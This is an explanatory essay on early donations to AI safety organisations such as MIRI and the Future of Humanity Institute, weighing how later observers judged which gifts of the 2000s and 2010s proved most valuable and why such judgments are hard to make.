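# Later judgments of early AI safety donations: which gifts of the 2000s and 2010s proved most valuable

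## Who gave to AI safety before 2020, and what it means to judge a gift afterwards

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field grew largely through private gifts. Between 2000 and 2019, a small number of donors funded its first organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. Donors, grantees and critics have since argued about which of these gifts did the most good. A retrospective assessment is a judgment, made years after a gift, of what the gift achieved. Two such assessments can disagree without either being wrong, because people ask different questions about the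 same gift.

### Three periods of giving

MIRI is the oldest of the group. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its early stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so its first donors were paying for an attempt to build such a machine. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's donors and institutions, dates its turn towards countering the risks to 2005. That winter PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, and he kept giving for years.

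Thiel and a few other big donors supplied most of the institute's revenue from 2002 to 2009, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a forum post that reviewed the tax filings of the institute, whose initials were then SIAI. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The post came from someone with no tie to the institute who had never donated to it, had expected to find a broad base of small gifts, and decided to give after examining its finances. The sums were still small. When GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, interviewed the institute in February 2011, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and Yudkowsky, the best paid of the four full-time employees it listed, earned about $80,000.

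In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small portion of it paid for the new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute's closing report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), records an initial term of three years and, in the early days, three salaried researchers besides the director. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

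Larger sums arrived from 2013. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that between March 2013 and February 2014, Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, Thiel gave $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000. Other individuals, with matching money from companies, added $690,000, so the three named donors supplied a little over half of the total. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* identifies Tallinn as a developer of Skype and McCaleb as the developer of the Ripple and Stellar currency exchange systems. MIRI put the growth over 2012 at about 75 per cent, but warned that the comparison was shaky because it had sold its annual conference and separated from a training organisation it used to house.

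MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gives $1,237,557 for the following year. Smaller donors were still giving too. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, reported that 263 people gave $631,957, an average of about $2,400 each, in MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then.

The best yearly figures for the field as a whole come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on reducing existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 these were almost entirely MIRI and FHI, with $1.75 million between them. Spending reached $3.28 million in 2015. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, which passed money on to researchers through a grants competition. Little of this appears in the 2015 figure, because AI Impacts tried to count money when researchers spent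 it and assumed that the grantees spent nothing until 2016. At the end of 2015, Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff call this a donation, although a pledge may not be paid in full.

Open Philanthropy was the main donor from 2015 to 2019. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between their foundation and GiveWell, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, it chose AI safety as a focus area in 2016, the year CHAI opened. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. The second grant alone exceeded AI Impacts' estimate of what the entire field had spent two years earlier. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff report that its grants in the area totaled $330 million by 2023.

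Rising cryptocurrency prices in 2017 led to several large gifts to MIRI, including one from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016 and estimated that they spent $6.56 million that year. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but described that figure as a very loose guess. These totals partly exaggerate the field's growth, because AI Impacts estimated that each safety researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year. When someone left a non-profit for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the field's estimated spending jumped, whether or not that person did more research there.

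MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives a sense of the change in scale. As of April 2026, it lists lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation, $1,631,447 for Tallinn and $15,925,143 for Open Philanthropy. These totals include matching money, and almost half of Open Philanthropy's comes from a single $7.7 million grant in 2020, after the period this section covers.

The table below sets out some of the gifts behind the later verdicts.

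| Donor | Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose | Source of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin | University of Oxford | 2005 | More than £70 million, a small part of it for FHI | Research on the future | Asterisk |
| Peter Thiel | MIRI | 2005–06 | Up to $100,000 | To match other donors' gifts | Timelines Wiki |
| Jed McCaleb | MIRI | 2013 | $525,000 in XRP | None reported | MIRI |
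| Peter Thiel | MIRI | 2013 | $250,000 | None reported | MIRI |
| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI | 2013 | $100,000 | None reported | MIRI |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10 million | Grants for AI safety research | Campos and Schiff |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | General support | Timelines Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | General support | Timelines Wiki |
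| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | On its defenders' account, a say in OpenAI's approach to safety | Campos and Schiff |

General support means that the recipient may spend the money as it sees fit. Even the amounts are uncertain. MIRI valued McCaleb's XRP at the price on the day he gave it. By late March 2014, it had sold about a quarter of the holding for about $227,000. At that rate, the whole holding would have sold for around $900,000.

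### What a verdict on a gift can mean

Someone who calls a gift a success may mean that the recipient did good work, that the work would not have happened without the gift, or that the donor chose well given what anyone knew at the time. Often these are not all true of the same gift.

In 2010, a hypothetical donor gives $50,000 to an institute that already has $150,000 for a summer school. Each place costs $10,000, so the school takes twenty students instead of fifteen. Ten years later, four of the twenty are respected safety researchers. The institute did well by ordinary standards, producing one such researcher for every $50,000, and the donor may feel entitled to credit for one of them. But if the institute admitted its strongest applicants first, and all four researchers were among the first fifteen, then all four would be doing the same work without the gift.

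The gift was not necessarily a mistake. The donor may have estimated in 2010 that each extra student had a one in ten chance of becoming such a researcher. Five extra places would then produce half a researcher in expectation, so a $50,000 gift was worth making for anyone who valued a researcher at more than $100,000. If the students' chances were independent, the probability that none of the five would succeed was 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the gift could have been a good bet and still have been more likely than not to produce no such researcher.

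The literature on giving has names for these distinctions. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the gift. In the example it is zero, at least if one counts only researchers. Average value is the total good divided by the dollars given, here one researcher per $50,000. Marginal value is the good done by the last dollar given, and here the last $50,000 produced no researchers.

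Marginal value can also be higher than average value. If the institute had needed the full $200,000 before it could open the school, the last $50,000 would have made the difference between four researchers and none. FHI's early finances suggest a milder case. Sandberg reprints a forum comment from those years in which the commenter complained that FHI, lacking unrestricted money, had to chase academic grants and do the less relevant work that came with them. An extra private dollar of general support could have moved a researcher's time from that work to the questions FHI cared about, and so might have done more than the average dollar in its budget.

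A gift's effect also depends on what other donors would have done. If a second donor had been ready to give the summer school its missing $50,000, the school would have gone ahead in full either way, and the first donor's real effect would be whatever the second donor did with the money instead. According to Campos and Schiff, defenders of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI argue similarly that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner. Critics think the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the world more dangerous. The dispute is therefore about both how large the grant's effect was and whether it was good to help OpenAI succeed.

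That second doubt makes even the simplest question, whether the recipient did well, hard to answer in this field. An environmental donor can look at water quality or carbon emissions. Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety has no such measure, because the catastrophes it hopes to prevent are rare or would happen only once, and if none occurs, nobody can tell which intervention, if any, prevented it. Donors rely on indirect signs such as papers published or people trained, and the value of those signs depends on a theory of where the danger lies. Campos and Schiff give the example of Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the community, which closed one of its main programmes because it could not be sure the programme had done more good than harm.

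*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes a trap in estimating what would have happened without a gift. A donor who funds only promising projects will see many of them succeed, but many would have succeeded without the donation. The post proposes estimating the chance of the desired outcome both with and without the grant, and reports a trial on 18 open proposals that ran an AI forecaster at three funding levels for each. The method is meant for donors who have yet to decide. Someone looking back years later needs the same comparison, but has seen only what happened with the gift.

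A gift to one organization can also help another. MIRI asked nearly all its donors who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. About 35 replied, and 21 of them named Yudkowsky's posts on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. FHI had started Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Sandberg describes it as the seed from which LessWrong grew. Some of MIRI's income in 2013 may therefore be a result of the money that kept FHI open in 2006, although Yudkowsky would surely have found readers somewhere. Anyone ranking gifts has to decide how to divide credit in such a chain.

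People can judge a gift ex ante, by what the donor could have known when giving, or ex post, by how things turned out. The donor of the summer school passes the ex ante test but fails the ex post one. Martin's gift to Oxford may be the reverse, or at least may have earned him credit for something nobody could have planned. Ranking him among the great early donors to AI safety is an ex post judgment, because FHI's early work centred on human enhancement. Artificial intelligence became a major focus only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found the chapter on AI outgrowing the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, his bestseller of 2014.

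Judging a gift by what was known when it was made requires a record from the time, and donors rarely leave one. Open Philanthropy is a partial exception. When it made its 2016 grant to MIRI, it published its reasoning, said whose opinions that reasoning reflected, and predicted that it would probably renew its support, which it did the next year. Anyone who now judges Thiel's matching offer or McCaleb's gift of XRP has to guess at the donor's reasons.

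### Hits-based giving

Some funders practice hits-based giving. They make many gifts, accepting that most will fail, in the hope that a few very large successes will make up for the rest. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, used the term in a Stanford Social Innovation Review essay to describe grants that are unlikely to work but would have a massive benefit if they did. He once thought a funder should make only the safest and the riskiest grants, but he now thinks good grants exist at every level of risk.

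This approach makes it hard to judge a funder by results. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $100,000, each with a 5 per cent chance of doing $10 million worth of good and otherwise doing none. The programme costs $2 million and has an expected value of $10 million, so it is an excellent use of money. Yet if the grants succeed or fail independently, about 36 per cent of funders who followed this policy would see all twenty fail (0.95 to the power of twenty). Others would have one big success and might take it for proof of their skill.

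The success or failure of a single grant is therefore weak evidence about a hits-based funder's judgment. It is fairer to assess all of the funder's grants together, including the failures. That is at least conceivable for Open Philanthropy's programme, but if a private donor made only one or two large gifts in the 2000s, it may be impossible to separate luck from judgment.

### Where the verdicts come from

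Most judgments of the early gifts are informal. Participants and donors have written histories on online forums, often from memory and with little access to accounts. Grantors have defended or regretted particular grants in interviews, where they can be questioned but seldom offer evidence beyond their own recollection. Organisations that shut down sometimes publish closing reports. Sandberg's is the fullest of these, and he warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". One evaluator has reviewed each grant that a single fund made in 2018 and 2019, many of them to individuals. Funders also write public letters about their record. In a recent one, Berger judges that his own organisation's early investments in AI safety brought a surprisingly large return.

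Journalists and academics have also written a few outside accounts, which cover people and ideas better than money. These accounts contain some small errors. For instance, Campos and Schiff date FHI's founding to 2003 and *Superintelligence* to 2013, while Sandberg gives 2005 and 2014.

There appears to be no comprehensive study that ranks these gifts by what they achieved. A yearly review of alignment research, which began on LessWrong in 2016, compares the organisations' output, but it is meant to help donors decide where to give next. The grant-by-grant evaluation is the closest to a systematic retrospective, but it covers only one fund over two years and leaves out the large gifts to MIRI, FHI and OpenAI that people argue about most.

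## Gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI's donors funded different things over the years, and later judges rate some of these much more highly than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about how to design a superhuman AI in 1998, two years before the institute existed, according to Timelines Wiki. The institute's first money came from his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

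From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, at first with Stanford University and with money from Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts about how to reason well, which became the core reading of the discussion site LessWrong. The institute also offered summer fellowships. Some of its work had little to do with AI. When GiveWell asked in February 2011 what the institute was doing, the staff first listed Michael Vassar's idea for a panel of eminent experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet. Mathematical research became the institute's main activity only in 2013.

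Thiel was the largest donor of the early years, but the amounts and dates of his gifts are hard to establish. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a web page that gives no sources for its figures, credits him with half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, well above the $125,000 in that year's tax filings. Other donors may not have used up the match, or the page may be wrong. Jaan Tallinn explained his support in an endorsement that MIRI published. He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he thought MIRI worth following "across 10 time zones". MIRI also had many smaller donors, and it counts 4,813 contributors over its whole history.

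### Karnofsky's verdict of 2012 and his change of mind

Holden Karnofsky's opinion of MIRI came to matter a great deal because he co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest donor. In his first published assessment, in June 2010, he said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit to learn more.

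Karnofsky made his full case in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness", meaning a way to specify the goals of a vastly superhuman AI so that its pursuit of them would be good for people. Karnofsky argued that such a theory would probably have no effect, and that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would raise it. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world checked the theory and found no flaw, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if someone then switched the machine on, because nobody could have tested the theory before everything depended on it.

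Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the best action itself. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so too, and he thought people could use a powerful tool to study how to build a safe agent. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent and, in his view, had never properly argued for this. He also gave more than 90 per cent odds that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

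Karnofsky also criticised the organisation. A thief had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Staff spent their time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular writing instead of the theory they said the world needed. Few impressive people endorsed its arguments, and he doubted that even Thiel did. Thiel's talks at the Summits gave him the impression that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default.

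He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later use, since withholding it would give the institute a reason to improve. He accepted that the institute should have some funding. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

By September 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of spending on AI risk, and he explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Much of his earlier scepticism had come from assuming that qualified experts would speak up if the danger were real. Since they did not, he thought they probably had good counterarguments that they were not bothering to make. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning, he came to think that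 most of the field was uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did most to change Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed the book before it came out, found its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. None of the criticisms he saw from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. Progress in deep learning also persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools.

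In the same document, Karnofsky considered how much he was to blame for having been wrong. He concluded that he had changed his mind because of new evidence, and that he had not been clinging to a fallacy or avoiding low-status company. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though he also granted that others had put in comparable effort, learned more and rationally disagreed with him.

He changed his mind mainly about the cause and the people around it. He credited MIRI with running itself better than before, but he did not say that its theory had persuaded him. As of 2026, his 2012 forecasts have a mixed record. He was wrong to expect the whole concern to fade, since the leading AI companies now build agents on purpose and research how to give AI systems acceptable goals. But his guess that the institute's eventual theory would be irrelevant has held up rather well.

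### Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016 to 2020

When Open Philanthropy considered its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it assessed the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered strong, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Most concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too much work to prove. Four technical advisers (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) divided the written work among themselves to review, and eight outside academics also reviewed it. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on the assessment, mostly on whether the research would make AI safer.

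One MIRI paper, on software that reasons reliably about programs like itself, impressed its outside reviewer, who thought few computer scientists could match it. The rest seemed competent but unremarkable. Open Philanthropy compared all the papers together to what a bright graduate student with no supervisor might produce in one to three years. Most of the advisers also doubted that solving these problems was essential to safety, and they agreed that the work was least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within two decades. Ten years later, all the leading systems use deep learning, so that condition looks much closer to being met.

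MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, their cool reception is weak evidence of how much progress it made, but the complaint about the research's relevance would still apply.

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000. The grant was partly a judgment of MIRI's past work. MIRI had been writing publicly about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some money for that. MIRI (2016) planned to use the grant, along with a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson, towards doubling its research team.

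Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, gave to MIRI for the first time at the end of that year. He found the graduate-student comparison unfair. He argued that stating a new problem precisely can be most of the work, even when the solution then turns out to be easy, and he thought MIRI's output might match that of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford. But he was no more convinced by MIRI's agenda than by anyone else's, and he gave mainly because he thought MIRI could make better use of additional money. Research that connected safety to mainstream machine learning was growing fast and needed people more than money, while MIRI had people lined up and had just missed a fundraising target. He guessed that a dollar would therefore achieve perhaps five to twenty times as much at MIRI, though he was very unsure of the number.

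He also rejected Karnofsky's 2012 recommendation to withhold money to make an organisation change. That seemed uncooperative to him, and he preferred to donate and voice his concerns. Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in its grant to MIRI, donated that year for much the same reasons.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, went further in defending the research. She argued that in a field with no agreed methods, good work can take years to become clear even to other specialists, and most of the value lies in a few unusual successes. She concluded that funders who reward whatever they can easily understand will steer researchers away from the projects that matter most. This is a reasonable account of how new fields develop, but the same argument could be made for a failing programme, so donors eventually need some evidence that distinguishes a promising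 programme from a failing one.

Open Philanthropy believed it had such a sign in 2017. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improving them over time. This was the only one of the original five results that no outside academic had reviewed earlier, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy now gave $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it thought the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable, which is the usual argument for a hits-based grant.

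The other reason for the increase was unrelated to MIRI's quality. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety and feared that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. A year later it had made several more, so it worried less about this.

The grants of 2019 and 2020 are harder to interpret as assessments of the institute's research. A committee of people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, set the amounts by pooling its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and it said so again in 2020, when the grant was almost three times as large. The increases are therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to think better of the research.

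| Year of grant | Amount | Period | Main stated basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Doubts about the research, set against MIRI's record and uncertainty about the review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Strong review of logical induction, less worry about signalling |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee's pooled judgment |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee's pooled judgment |

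The four grants add up to about $14.6 million. After the last one, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for two years, at $4.38 million a year, which is more than twice what MIRI spent in 2016. Open Philanthropy says that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for all of the last grant. MIRI had announced that $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with Delo after prosecutors charged him.

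These grants also make Cotton-Barratt's gift look less important. He gave when MIRI was short of money, but within a year Open Philanthropy was aiming to pay half of MIRI's budget and cryptocurrency donors were giving large sums. His donation may have let MIRI make some hires a year earlier, but it probably did not determine whether MIRI could hire at all.

### What became of the research

MIRI itself has given one of the harshest judgments of how it used this money. In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, it told supporters that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. It had not published most of that work, so outsiders cannot easily check whether any of it was worth saving. In early 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky and Nate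 Soares published a book for the general public in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The admission bears directly on the grants from 2017 onwards, which paid researchers' salaries while the failed projects were under way. It does not quite settle the argument about the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, because MIRI began those projects afterwards and they were a different line of work.

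The 2017 grant could still have been a sensible hits-based bet, since Open Philanthropy had a new piece of evidence and said openly that success was unlikely. The 2020 grant is harder to defend this way. It was the largest of the four, and Open Philanthropy published no new evidence about the research with it. A donor who wants to learn from the decision cannot tell whether the committee knew more than it wrote down.

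Donors have kept giving to MIRI since it changed course. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years raised $1.8 million from individuals and $1.6 million in matching funds, against a goal of $6 million. Moskovitz then gave $10 million, more than any Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

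These gifts paid for a campaign to warn the public and governments, so they are not necessarily a favourable judgment on the earlier ones. Someone can admire the campaign and still think the mathematics was a poor use of money. About 155 of the roughly 350 donors to the fundraiser had given before, and they supplied 62 per cent of the money from individuals, so many past supporters clearly do not feel cheated. At most, the older gifts kept together a group that donors now want to fund for different work.

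### People and ideas

The better case for the early gifts is that they brought people into the field. A 2018 forum history, written for individual donors, examined the oldest organisations' work up to about 2010 and which of its effects had lasted. Its author thought MIRI might deserve part of the credit for the existence of an AI safety community. Yudkowsky's early writing seemed to have convinced some key individuals, and LessWrong and its local meetups had shaped the community's culture. A substantial number of people appeared to have chosen careers in AI safety as a result. The author judged the early papers less favourably, seeing little later research that built on any of them except the work on decision theory.

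This evidence is thin, as the author acknowledged. The history consists of rough notes based on published timelines and personal knowledge. It attempts a count only for the summer fellowships. Two of the author's acquaintances traced their full-time work on AI safety to the fellowships, and the author guessed that there were at least two more such people. Nobody seems to have checked how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

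Karnofsky's own career is better documented. In 2007 he met Vassar, Carl Shulman and others from the circle around Yudkowsky's blogs, who introduced him to the idea that advanced AI might be dangerous. By 2016 he was directing the largest pool of money in the field. If MIRI's early donors deserve even a small share of the credit for that, their gifts would look very cost-effective.

But Karnofsky's account gives these gifts less credit. He heard the argument from the institute's supporters for years and rejected it. He accepted it after *Superintelligence*, which came from Oxford, and a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. MIRI may have helped persuade him by making him familiar with the idea, but it may also have slowed him down, since he took the staff's unrealistic view of their own abilities as a reason for doubt. Open Philanthropy similarly complained in 2016 that MIRI's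 odd and tactless way of talking about alignment had often put mainstream AI researchers off the subject.

It is also unclear how much of the influential writing depended on the gifts. Yudkowsky was publishing before he had an institute, so he would probably have gone on writing in some form. But the Sequences took an enormous amount of work, and he could hardly have kept up the pace with another full-time job. The institute's early budgets were modest, and it is quite plausible that a few careers and a worldwide discussion site were worth the money.

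If the 2018 history is roughly right, the most valuable donations were the early ones from Thiel and a handful of others. Open Philanthropy gave all of its $14.6 million after MIRI had turned to full-time research. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the staff were neglecting theory for LessWrong, rationality training and popular writing. Within a year the institute had sold the Summit, separated from its rationality-training group and begun to concentrate on mathematics. In hindsight, it gave up much of its successful work to do more research that did not succeed.

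His review may not have caused this, since the new leadership was already making changes. MIRI may also have been right to change. It had attracted its first few hundred followers when almost nobody else was talking about the subject. By 2015 *Superintelligence* was already a bestseller, and another year of blogging might have added very little.

### The Summit and DeepMind

Some critics think that MIRI's donors helped create the danger they feared, because the Singularity Summit they funded to spread warnings about AI helped a company build it sooner. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were among the founders of DeepMind, a London company set up in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. By the usual account, they used that year's Summit to pitch the company to Thiel, who became its biggest early investor. Google bought DeepMind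 in 2014, and it became one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

The connection was only partly accidental. Legg already took part in discussions on Yudkowsky's blog, as Karnofsky mentioned in his review. In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn defended the Summit as a place for people to discuss and spread ideas about AI (GiveWell, 2011). He seems to have been right, but an event that attracts people who take superhuman AI seriously will also attract people who want to build it and investors who might fund them.

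Defenders reply that DeepMind might well have found other backers. Its founders were talented and determined, and Tallinn and Elon Musk, like Thiel, invested early. If another investor would have funded it within a few months, the Summit's effect on the pace of AI development was small.

This reply is weakened by Tallinn's own ties to MIRI, since he donated to it and followed its ideas. He could still have helped if Hassabis and Legg had only missed Thiel at the Summit, but if MIRI had never existed, he might not have been interested in such a company at all. Very few investors took general AI seriously in 2010, so losing both Thiel and Tallinn could have mattered more than it would today. It is unknown how long DeepMind would then have taken to raise its first money.

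Even a clear answer would not settle whether the effect was bad. DeepMind's founders knew the arguments about risk, and if their company had started later, a team that had never heard those arguments might have led the field instead. This will not much reassure someone who thinks that any acceleration is dangerous.

The charge also applies to only some of the gifts. The institute sold the Summit in December 2012, so Open Philanthropy's later grants cannot have contributed to it. Thiel's gifts did contribute, and ordinary donors' gifts before 2010 did in a small way. These same gifts look best when judged by the number of people they brought into the field. The 2018 history does not compare the two effects, because its author had no idea what the Summits had achieved.

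The later giving of Thiel and Tallinn hints at what each concluded. MIRI lists Tallinn as a recent contributor and Thiel's foundation as a past one, meaning the foundation has given less than $500 in the past five years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, supplied the matching funds for MIRI's 2025 fundraiser and has given it another $3.4 million in total. Tallinn evidently still thinks MIRI is worth funding. Thiel may have stopped for any number of reasons, but if Karnofsky was right in 2012 that he mainly wanted technology to move faster, then his gifts served that aim very well by leading him to meet the founders of DeepMind.

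## Gifts to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

MIRI's early donors paid for people who worked outside the universities, while FHI's donors paid to bring some of the same concerns into Oxford. According to the 2018 forum history that gave MIRI part of the credit for the AI safety community, FHI had probably done even more to shape that community's culture.

### James Martin's gift

James Martin made his fortune in information technology and then wrote about the future. By 2005 he was planning to fund research on it at Oxford, where Nick Bostrom was finishing a British Academy fellowship, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom was interested in human enhancement and in existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.

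*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) gives the fullest account of how Bostrom got the money. Ough, a journalist, visited FHI in its best years and plainly liked the place. He reports that Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, told Bostrom about Martin's plans, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. FHI's staff liked to say that the university seated the two men together at a dinner, where Bostrom won Martin over. Bostrom no longer remembers the order of the dinners and says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so the dinner story rests on second-hand memories.

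Sandberg estimates that Martin gave FHI a total of £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, including extensions after the first three years. That is under £200,000 a year, and less than 2 per cent of the £70 million Martin gave Oxford in 2005. The money paid for temporary contracts and an ugly office for Bostrom and a few researchers, who did not have to teach.

Bostrom would probably have stayed in academic life without the gift. He had already lectured at Yale and published some of his best-known papers, including one on existential risk and one arguing that we might be living in a computer simulation. But a normal post would have required him to teach, and few employers would have let him hire others to study human extinction. Sandberg recalls that academic funders wanted prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI had none of these. He may be biased, since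 he worked at FHI for eighteen years, but it is hard to name anyone else who would have paid for such an institute in 2005.

It is less clear that Martin deserves credit for picking FHI. His money created a school of research institutes at Oxford, and FHI was one of them. He seems to have taken a special interest in it, and he spoke up for it when he visited. But his gift was closer to broad funding for research about the future, and one small part of it turned out to matter a great deal for AI safety.

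### Later funders

The school that Martin founded made FHI a second large grant in 2011, for work on long-range technological change. In 2009 Martin had offered the school another $50 million if other donors matched it, and they did. Some of the second grant may therefore have come from those donors. Sandberg gives most of the sums in the table below.

| Funder | Date | Amount | What it paid for |
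|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through his Oxford school | 2006–12 | £1.3 million | Setting up and running FHI |
| The same school | 2012–14 | £1.2 million | Research on future technology |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–16 | £0.9 million | Research on risk in the insurance business |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Various |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI safety research |
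| European Research Council | Mid-2010s | €2 million | Research on decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Expansion of FHI's work |

The Future of Life Institute awarded its money, which came from Elon Musk, through a grants competition. The Leverhulme Trust also gave £10 million for a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. FHI took part in the centre but did not own it, and it is unclear how much of the money reached FHI.

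Up to 2016, FHI got about 60 per cent of its money from Martin's school, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, not counting research grants such as the European ones. The total was roughly £4.2 million over eleven years. Open Philanthropy then gave more than three times as much in two grants.

Pound for pound, Amlin's money probably did less for AI safety than money from Martin or private donors, which FHI could spend on its own questions. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same few catastrophe models. The problem was real, and FHI produced a way of scoring it, but Sandberg admits that the subject was not a natural fit and that FHI later handed it to another group.

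### Paid time and *Superintelligence*

FHI's first three-year term ended in 2008, and in 2009 Bostrom began the book on existential risk that became *Superintelligence*. If Martin's school had let FHI lapse, as one might expect of a three-year project, Bostrom would have had to write it somewhere else. Martin's admirers often credit his gift with the book, but the people who renewed the funding and the private donors of those years also deserve some of the credit.

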